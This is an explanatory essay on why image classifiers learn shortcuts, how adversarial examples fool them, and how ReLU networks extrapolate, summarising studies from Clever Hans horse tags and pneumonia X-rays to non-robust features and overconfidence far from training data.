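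Simplicity bias doesn't fully determine which features a classifier relies on, however. The ground-only classifier scores 95% on the test set, but so does one that uses only shape and fails on the 5% of animals that are lying down or half hidden. In the new place, the first scores 50% and the second still scores 95%. D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for cases like this, where the training data and the test score don't determine which of the two classifiers the engineers will get. This is why the networks they retrained could match on test scores and still differ on stress tests.

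### A tag in the corner

Researchers often name shortcut-taking after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to read his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories of object. One was a deep network that had already learned from the much larger ImageNet collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small patches of a picture and separates the categories with a weighted sum of them. It is not a neural network. On horses the two were almost level, with average precision of 81.6%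 for the network and 80.5% for the older design. (A classifier gets 100% on this measure if it ranks every horse picture above every other picture.)

The researchers then divided each output score among the pixels of the picture, working backwards through the classifier so that the pixels' shares added up to the score. For the network, the largest shares fell on the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, they fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Editing the pictures confirmed that this classifier relied on the tag. It no longer detected the horse when the tag was removed, and it detected a horse in a picture of a sports car in a meadow when the tag was pasted on. Removing the tag barely changed the network's output. Researchers had used this collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

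But the network also had its own shortcut. It accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the oblong ones by repeating the border pixels. Around aeroplanes this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. When the researchers padded the pictures differently, the network's outputs changed strongly. They had missed the shortcut when they inspected the pixel maps by eye, and discovered it only after a program sorted the maps into groups.

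Lapuschkin and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference over horses, and it fits the cow example. The older classifier computes separate statistics for fixed regions of the picture, which makes a tag in one corner very easy to pick out. The network had already learned to recognise many kinds of animal from ImageNet, so the horse was an easy feature for it too.

### X-rays and hospitals

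Medical researchers have documented more serious cases. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a hospital network in Indiana. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

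A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. On the Mount Sinai X-rays alone it scored 0.805, and on the NIH ones alone 0.733. The combined score could exceed both because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's, so recognising the hospital was a good way to rank the patients. Ranking them by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

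Recognising which hospital an X-ray came from is easy. A network trained to do it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in disease rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of all patients in the set had pneumonia. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

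| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks that scored highest on X-rays from the hospitals where they were trained did worse in Indiana than the network trained on the balanced set. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by almost plus or minus 0.1, but the comparison with the scores from the training hospitals is clear. The balanced network did about equally well everywhere, and the networks trained at a single hospital showed no significant drop in Indiana, which suggests that such networks do learn something about lungs.

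The first networks for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays had a worse version of the same problem. Developers typically took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negatives from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a network using positives from scientific publications and websites and negatives from the NIH. Its performance fell by half on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

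The researchers also swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the infected patient. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a network at a hospital that supplied none of its training data may not be enough to expose shortcuts, because some also work at other hospitals. For example, the patients' position in the picture differed between positive and negative X-rays in both of their collections, so using position would have helped a network keep some of its score in Spain. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

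Later work attributes much of the problem to how people gathered the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for giveaway differences in sharpness and contrast. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had assembled. Adding more data does not necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which names shortcut learning as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically usable models.

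### Confidence from a few pixels

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) shows that networks can also be confident about scraps of a picture that look meaningless to people. The researchers blanked out pixels step by step, each time removing those that mattered least to the network's confidence. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. With 95% of each picture blanked out, networks trained on whole pictures still labelled the remainder as accurately as before, at about 92.5% for one design. Four people who tried to label a sample of these scraps got 19% right, compared with roughly 94% for people on whole pictures.

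On ImageNet, a classifier needed an average of only 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels clustered towards the borders and often included no part of the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

This doesn't show that the networks normally rely on borders. The program searched for pixels that were enough for a network to classify the picture, and the network's answer to a whole picture may depend on others. When the same networks were given a random 5% of the pixels, they did no better than guessing. But even random pixels contain some information, because new networks trained and tested on random 5% samples reached about 50% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues describe such patterns as valid statistical signals, since they also hold in the test set. Unlike adversarial examples,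 which someone alters on purpose, these pixels keep their original values.

The experiment also illustrates underspecification, as two networks had learned to get the same answers from different evidence. One labelled its own 5% scraps of the pictures with 94.8% accuracy. The other, which had the same design and training pictures but different starting weights, labelled the first one's scraps with 25.8% accuracy.

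### Texture or shape?

For several years, many researchers thought that ordinary image classifiers rely on texture, largely because of a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures with conflicting clues, such as the outline of a boat filled with the texture of chairs. When categorizing these pictures, people mostly went by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly went by texture. A network that labels cats by their fur seems to have learned what fur looks like without learning about cats.

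*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the experiment was unfair to the networks. The "textures" contained colours and pieces of outline, so a network that seemed to choose texture might have been responding to a small shape. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which matters because a convolutional network adds up evidence from all over the picture. The people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

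They therefore removed the conflict between clues and weakened one kind of clue at a time. Twenty people and a dozen networks labelled 800 photographs in 16 categories, and each person had a fifth of a second per picture. Cutting a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the overall shape, while a 6-by-6 grid also disrupts the shapes of parts. A smoothing filter reduces texture but keeps most edges, and converting the picture to grey removes colour. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

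| | Overall shape spoiled | Local shape spoiled | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The performance of the basic ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, fell far more when images lost local shape than when they lost texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture.

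That conclusion is a little too strong. By the researchers' measurements, the filter removed only about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle destroyed more than four fifths of the shape information. A classifier that relied equally on both would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle. The basic ResNet50 also lost about ten times as much accuracy as people did when texture was reduced. It seems to rely on local shape most, but also to rely on texture much more than people do.

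The two experiments also measure different things. Geirhos and colleagues tested which feature a classifier follows when two conflict, while Burgert and colleagues tested how well it performs when one is missing, so both results can be correct. However, texture bias is not built into convolutional networks. The two ResNet50s in the table have the same design, yet a modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy that remained when local shape was disrupted.

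The features a classifier relies on also depend on the subject matter. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50s on other kinds of image, the models for medical images relied more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. Relying on texture makes sense for aerial and satellite images, since a field of wheat, for example, has no particular outline.

### When the better feature is in the data

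In the cases so far, something in the data misled the classifier. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that did badly without being misled in this way. The researchers photographed slices of prostate tissue with the coloured stain that pathologists normally use, and also in ten bands of infrared light, which carry chemical information that the stain doesn't show. They then trained a ResNet50 on each set of images to detect tumours. The infrared network should have had the advantage, but it scored 76.4% on new patients, while the network trained on stained slices scored 83.9%.

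The infrared images did contain the information needed for classification. Another network could convert them into imitation stained images, and a classifier trained on those reached 83.2%. The researchers then blurred the infrared images until only one average value per band remained. A network trained on these averages did almost exactly as well as one trained on the full images, although performance on the stained images fell by more than 20 points after the same treatment. The network trained on full infrared images had in effect learned the overall colour of the tissue and very little about its structure.

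Oh and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias. The average spectrum is a real sign of cancer and predicts it fairly well, so training put little pressure on the model to learn anything more, much as the pressure to use shape faded in the cow example. They also point out that the infrared score looks respectable, so nobody would have noticed this from the score alone.

Models can also learn shortcuts without labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions Clever Hans behaviour in anomaly detection, where a model typically learns what normal examples are like and flags whatever differs. Such a model can learn an accidental feature of the normal examples as easily as a classifier can learn a tag.

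### A lack of understanding or a badly posed task?

The horse classifier can reasonably be defended, because its makers trained it to match the labels in a particular set of pictures, where the tag was a good sign of a horse. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two well-known critics of AI, made a similar point when they retold the tank story in 1992. They wrote that if a network generalises in an unexpected way, one could equally well say that it was using a different definition all along. This is the disjunction problem again, since nothing in the tagged pictures settled whether the label meant "horse" or "horse or tag".

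Animals also make such mistakes. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to attack tanks, using its own tanks for practice. In battle the dogs sought out Soviet tanks instead of German ones, probably because of the smell of the fuel. The dogs had learned something other than what their trainers meant to teach, but we would hardly infer that dogs understand nothing.

The hospital networks' reliance on local pneumonia rates is even easier to justify. A doctor who knows that a third of the patients on a ward have pneumonia is right to consider this when an X-ray is unclear. But she would stop relying on that figure if she moved to another hospital, because she knows it describes only that ward. A network's weights stay the same when it is used at another hospital, so it would keep relying on the old rate.

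Sometimes a classifier relies on the wrong feature entirely because of the task it was given. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that learned to detect the tubes might do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A better understanding of X-rays would not help if the labels and the tubes always went together.

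A classifier that learned the wrong thing because its task was badly posed has still learned the wrong thing. Hans's questioners also set him a bad test, and he still didn't understand what they said. A classifier that needs the tag cannot recognise an untagged horse, so it fails on an ability-based account. It also fails on a model-based account, because a representation of the tag drives its output on those pictures. This conclusion applies to one classifier and one subject. It doesn't extend to networks in general, since the network trained on the same kind of pictures did not need the tag.

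Networks don't divide cleanly into those that take shortcuts and those that don't. In *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much each of a network's internal channels contributed to a label, and how far this differed from the average for that label in training. The differences for ordinary test errors, unfamiliar kinds of picture and shortcut learning all fell along one continuous range. This fits the view of philosophers who think that understanding comes in degrees.

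The infrared network's failure is the hardest to blame on the data. The network was like a pathologist who judges tissue only by its average colour when the cells are plainly visible. The labels were sound, no tag or token revealed the answer, and a converted version of the same images was enough to train a better classifier.

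## Why can tiny changes to an image flip a classifier's answer?

Once someone points out the grass or the copyright tags, it is easy to see how a network came to rely on them, but networks also respond to differences that nobody can see. In the best-known example, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it a gibbon after researchers change the pixels by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong.

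*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) concludes from such failures that classifiers with excellent test scores are not learning the true concepts behind the labels, but have built "a Potemkin village" that works on natural data and fails on inputs that would rarely occur naturally. The classifier that mislabels the altered panda image also seems to fail Freeborn's test of stability under irrelevant changes. But much of the later debate is about whether such changes are irrelevant, since a detail invisible to people might still carry information about the label.

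### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and his co-authors explain the effect with simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier computes a label's score as a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing one input by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but changing all 1,000 by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 1.0. If the classifier had two labels and gave the right one a probability of 0.6, lowering the right label's score by 1.0 relative to the other's would reduce that probability to 0.36 and flip the answer.

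The score moves by the size of the change to each input, times the average size of the weights, times the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and weights of the same size, the score would move by 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so with 1,000 inputs they would typically move the score by about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03. This is why a classifier can tolerate a little camera noise and still fail on a change no larger than the noise.

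According to the linear explanation, deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, whereas earlier researchers had suspected that they were too nonlinear. If the linear explanation is right, much simpler models should have the same weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a purely linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Its error rate was 99% on altered digits that people could still read easily.

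But the arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. Suppose the task is to tell white pictures from black ones, with white pixels recorded as 1 and black pixels as −1. If all 1,000 weights are 0.1, a white picture scores 100 and a black one −100, so shifting the score by 1.0 doesn't change the answer. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports a similar objection by Tanay and Griffin, who showed that linear classifiers for some kinds of data have no adversarial examples. Small changes can flip the answer only if the classifier relies on faint patterns.

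The simplest version of the linear argument assumes that a picture and its altered copy lie on the same flat piece of the network's folded surface. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie on different pieces, with more folds in the adversarial direction than in a random one. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found in controlled experiments that linearity is one cause among several, and that the geometry of the categories tends to be a more direct one. The linear argument still explains how many tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but not why training would give weight to patterns that people can't see.

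### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that classifiers learn patterns that tiny changes can disrupt because those patterns help to predict the label. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, which means f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays at or above zero after the worst permitted small change to every picture. Suppose two features each have an average of 0.5. If small changes can lower the first feature's average only to 0.4, it is robust. If they can lower the second's to −1.5, it is useful but non-robust, because the changes can make it point to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards both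 features equally, since their averages on unchanged pictures are the same.

To find out whether useful non-robust features exist in real pictures, the researchers trained a network on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. They then built a new training set by choosing a different category for each picture, altering the picture slightly so that the network assigned it to that category, and relabelling it to match. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, the new set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

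They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, then tested it on unaltered photographs with the right labels. In one version, they chose each new category at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a "cat". They repeated both versions on a reduced form of ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of unaltered test photographs that the new networks labelled correctly.

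| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures, right labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten categories would give 10%. The third row is the most surprising because of its fixed rule. Everything that looked like a dog had the label "cat", so a network trained on that set could have learned the labels from what people see. It would then have labelled normal dogs as cats and scored close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it had learned a good deal from the alterations instead, and what it learned also holds for unaltered photographs. If the alterations had only exploited accidental quirks of the first network, the second network should have learned nothing about real dogs from them.

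This would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others with different designs, since networks trained on similar data would learn many of the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by the first network's adversarial examples.

In a companion experiment, the researchers started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which uses altered pictures with their correct labels. They rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features this network used. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt pictures was fairly accurate and fairly resistant to small changes. The weakness therefore depends partly on the data, not just on how networks learn.

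### What the replies changed

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations contained faint traces of features that people recognise. He trained a simple classifier on the relabelled pictures using only robust features. With random new labels, it scored 23.5% on normal test pictures, so part of the 63.3% probably came from such traces. With the fixed rule, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. His results therefore weaken the evidence in the second row of the table but support the third.

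Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when nobody has altered the pictures. He trained a network briefly, until it labelled 63.1% of test pictures correctly. He then ran it on its training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, along with its wrong labels. A new network trained only on these mistakes labelled 49.7% of the test pictures correctly. He also had a network trained on handwritten digits label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and those labels then labelled 91% of real digits correctly.

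Wallace concludes that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of this. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that the leaked information must consist of useful features. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and the second network will learn the same association. In Wallace's experiment, the first network's mistakes determine which picture gets which wrong label, so the pairing itself carries information. But under the fixed rule, the researchers set the labels in advance, so the useful information has to be in the alterations.

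The most important correction came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He made altered pictures that fooled their target network 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network of the same design only 0.8% of the time. The usual kind of altered picture fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his pictures, the network trained on them scored 2.5% on the normal test. It had learned to match the visible animals to their wrong labels and had learned nothing useful from the alterations.

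Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile without any faint patterns to learn. He used the black-and-white task, for which a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. He added a little noise to the pixels and gave a tenth of the training pictures the wrong label. Once a deep network had trained long enough to fit almost all of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on nearly every test picture. Early in training, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was robust.

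Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Some do, while others come from faults in the network's fit, so fixing those faults would not remove the problem. The useful features may also be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless on their own but are entangled with patterns people recognise, while others respond to accidents of the dataset.

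### Real patterns or artefacts?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that these features may be artefacts, rather than random noise or patterns that belong to the data. Artefacts are regular, repeatable patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch, although the horn hasn't changed. A listener could wrongly conclude that the horn did change, but someone who knows why the pitch seems to drop can use it to calculate the train's speed. Weather forecasters use the same effect to track storms.

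Whether an artefact is useful depends on what we want to predict. When engineers use smooth waves to rebuild a signal that has a sudden jump, the result overshoots at the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. A doctor could use the overshoot in a heartbeat recording to time the beats, but an engineer who used its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could make a serious mistake. Similarly, an invisible pattern that reliably accompanies cats in a collection of photographs could help us label more of those photographs, but it could mislead us if we used it to draw conclusions about cats.

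Buckner thinks we shouldn't dismiss a feature just because people can't perceive it. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people. He adds that the features we find natural are the ones evolution equipped us to notice, and that science has often done better by going beyond them. Networks may predict how proteins fold partly by using patterns too complicated for any person to grasp. He suggests separating such discoveries from artefacts by checking whether very different methods find the same feature. Adversarial examples transfer between networks, but this is only weak evidence of that kind, because the networks usually have similar training and may share their artefacts.

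Ilyas and colleagues have a good answer to the claim that networks learn nothing real, but a weaker one to the claim that networks don't understand what they label. The altered image still shows the same panda, even though whatever the network detected in the original has changed.

### Nonsense images

Networks can also give high confidence to images that contain no object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had a program generate images and keep those to which a network gave the highest confidence. For a network that read handwritten digits, the program soon produced patterns that looked nothing like digits but received a median confidence of 99.99%. A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool with patterns resembling television static, which received a median confidence of about 22% and reached 99% for only 45 of the 1,000 categories. Regular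 patterns of lines and shapes received a median confidence of 88%.

A network with a softmax output can't answer "none of these", but it can spread its probability across many labels. Here the network put nearly all of its probability on one label. The researchers retrained the digit network with the fooling images under an extra label for nonsense, but the program found new images that fooled it, even after many rounds.

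Nguyen and colleagues noticed that many of the regular patterns contain features of the object the network labeled them as. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has orange on the blue of water. Many images repeat one element, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence a little. The researchers infer that the network had learned the parts of objects more than their overall structure, since a real remote control has far fewer buttons than the image.

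If the parts are visible, people might be able to guess what the network would call each image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 of these images, each with the network's label and a label taken from another image. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. When another group chose from all 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. The result was similar when the researchers asked "What is this?" Zhou and Firestone concluded that human and machine classification of such images are robustly related.

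Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) and found much less agreement. The 88% is the share of people who matched the network's labels more often than chance, and with 48 labels to choose from, two matches in 48 images were enough. By this measure, even people who couldn't see the images would show 45% agreement. On average, people chose the network's label for about 10% of the images. That is well above the 2% expected from guessing, but none of the 335 people in the two versions of the task agreed with the network on even half of the images. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, including one labelled "chain-link fence" that looks like a chain-link fence.

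In new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues asked people to choose among four labels for each of ten images, so guessing would match the network's label 25% of the time. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the alternatives shared some visible feature of the image. The network labelled one image, a glowing orange curve, "volcano" with over 99% confidence, but to people it could as easily be a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. The researchers picked these alternatives by hand to be difficult, so 28.5% is not a typical level of agreement either. But the network also had "lighter" and "table lamp" among its 1,000 options, and still put almost all of its probability on "volcano". For static-like images that the researchers generated themselves, people chose the network's label no more often than chance would predict.

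### Do adversarial changes affect people?

Altered photographs are a different test, because people can easily see what they show. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made the task harder by showing each picture for about a fifteenth of a second. Thirty-eight people had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. Some pictures had an alteration that made networks choose the wrong label. Others had the same alteration turned upside down, which spoils the picture about as much but has little effect on networks. The alterations changed brightness by up to 32 steps on a scale of 256, which is enough to see.

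The adversarial changes influenced people's choices. In an experiment of the same design, reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial change than with the upside-down one. Part of the difference may be due to the change covering up useful details, since a smaller difference remained when people had unlimited time. Dujmović and colleagues point out that the effect on people is small, whereas networks misclassify the same pictures with high confidence.

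Veerabadran and colleagues therefore designed a test with much smaller changes and no time limit. They showed people two altered copies of one picture, such as a picture of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. One copy had a change that pushed networks towards "cat", and the other had a change that pushed them towards a different label. When the changes were at most two brightness steps, people chose the "cat" copy 52% of the time. A network not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. The human preference was tiny, but with nearly 400 participants it was too consistent to be chance. People's choices between the same two copies also shifted when the researchers asked about the other label.

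No participant in this experiment mistook an omelette for a cat. Human vision apparently registers some of the same faint patterns that networks use, but gives them very little weight when the object's shape is clearly visible. This supports Ilyas and colleagues' view that some of the patterns are not just quirks of a network. It also suggests that the networks err because they weigh evidence poorly.

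### How robust are networks now?

The main defence is adversarial training. In an early trial, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a digit classifier's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. Later methods search more thoroughly for the most damaging change at each step of training. They generally need larger networks, and they protect best against the kinds of change used in training.

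This defence has not solved the problem. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, from a committee chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that a better understanding of models' internals had helped both attackers and defenders, "without a clear winner". The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses, but this has proved hard to achieve.

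Adversarial training can still make a network's weaknesses more like ours. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a digit classifier by Madry and colleagues that changed its answer mainly when the image was altered in ways meaningful to people, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4. It also describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo searched for changes that would fool adversarially trained image classifiers. The changes they found also altered people's judgements of pictures shown for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect.

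Those changes were small, but much larger than the ones that fool ordinary networks. They measured up to 30 on a scale where two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Changing every number in a picture of that size by one brightness step measures about 1.5 on the same scale, and roughly that change was enough to turn the panda into a gibbon.

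## What do models predict far from their training data?

Networks in use receive some inputs that differ greatly from their training data, such as a sensor reading higher than any on record, or a pencil sketch when every training picture was a photograph. Extrapolation means making predictions for inputs outside the range of the training data. It is easiest to follow in a regression model with a single input, because the whole function can be plotted on a graph.

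### Straight lines beyond the data

Suppose a ReLU network learns to square numbers from examples between 0 and 1, and its graph consists of two straight pieces that join the correct values at 0, 0.5 and 1. Those values are 0, 0.25 and 1, so the pieces have slopes of 0.5 and 1.5. Two neurons can compute this function as 0.5 × ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5). Neither neuron switches on or off above 0.5, so the second piece continues with the same slope for all larger x. At x = 3 the network outputs 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4, but the right answer is 9.

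| x | x squared | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 14.5 |

A larger network would be much more accurate between 0 and 1 but hardly more accurate outside that range. With ten equal pieces, the largest error between 0 and 1 falls from 0.0625 to 0.0025. The last piece then has a slope of 1.9, so the output at x = 3 is 4.8, while the correct value is 9. As the number of pieces grows, the slope approaches 2 and the output approaches 5. If the graph has no bends above 1, more data between 0 and 1 will not bring the output closer to 9 than that.

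Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the predictions of ReLU networks follow nearly straight lines beyond the training data, even though the networks' random starting weights could put bends there. They trained networks of various sizes on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions beyond the data. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means an exact line. They also proved that, for an idealised network with one very wide internal layer, the slope of the output approaches a constant along any direction away from the origin. The difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to one over the distance.

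These networks therefore failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. They could extrapolate linear functions very far, but only if the training examples covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input had the same value in every example, because more than one formula then fits the data. For example, if the second input, b, is always 1, 3a + 2b and 3a + 2 give the same answers on all the training data but different answers once b changes. Xu and colleagues connect this to shortcuts, because a dataset in which camels appear only in deserts also lacks some combinations of features.

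An engineer can change how a network extrapolates by changing its design. When Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a rule that squares each neuron's total, a two-layer network extrapolated a quadratic function well. A four-layer network did not, because squaring a square produces higher powers. Design also explains why some networks that process graphs, such as road maps, work on maps much larger than those in training. To find the length of the shortest route to a town, one adds the length of each road into the town to the length of the shortest route to that road's start, and takes the smallest total. If the engineer builds in the choice of the smallest total, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear.

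### Even and odd numbers

Freeborn recounts that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a three-layer network on a still simpler function, f(x) = x, using a small set of even numbers. The network worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones.

This happens even though the function is linear and 7 lies between 6 and 8, because of how the numbers are encoded. In the best-known version of Marcus's test, the network receives each binary digit as a separate input. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the last digit is another input that never varied in training. Gradient descent adjusts a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights on the last digit never change. The network also learns to output 0 as the last digit, because that was always the right answer. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, it will tend to return 1110, which is 14.

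Marcus takes the result as evidence that the network did not learn the rule. It did not learn the rule he had in mind, but "copy every digit except the last, and write 0 there" fits all the training examples as well as "copy every digit" does. Someone who expects the network to return 15 when given 15 is relying on something the examples do not contain.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

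Straight-line extrapolation can make a classifier more confident as inputs move farther from its training data. Softmax turns differences between class scores into probabilities, and those differences keep growing when they follow a sloping straight line.

When a classifier with two labels scores one label 2 higher than the other, its confidence in the higher-scoring label is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Suppose the input is on the outermost piece of the surface, and the scores there are proportional to the input. Multiplying every number in the input by 5 then raises the difference to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995. The confidence rises even though the new input is further from anything in the training data.

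Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input eventually makes a ReLU classifier assign nearly all its probability to one label. The network's surface consists of finitely many flat pieces, each covering a convex region, meaning that a straight line between two points of the region never leaves it. A straight path outward from the origin therefore cannot leave a region and return, so it eventually stays in one region. There, every label's score changes at a constant rate along the path. The score with the highest rate overtakes the others and its lead grows without limit, so its label's probability approaches 1. The theorem assumes that no two labels' scores have identical slopes in that region, and such a match would be very unusual in a trained network.

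Hein and colleagues also measured how far out the effect begins. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

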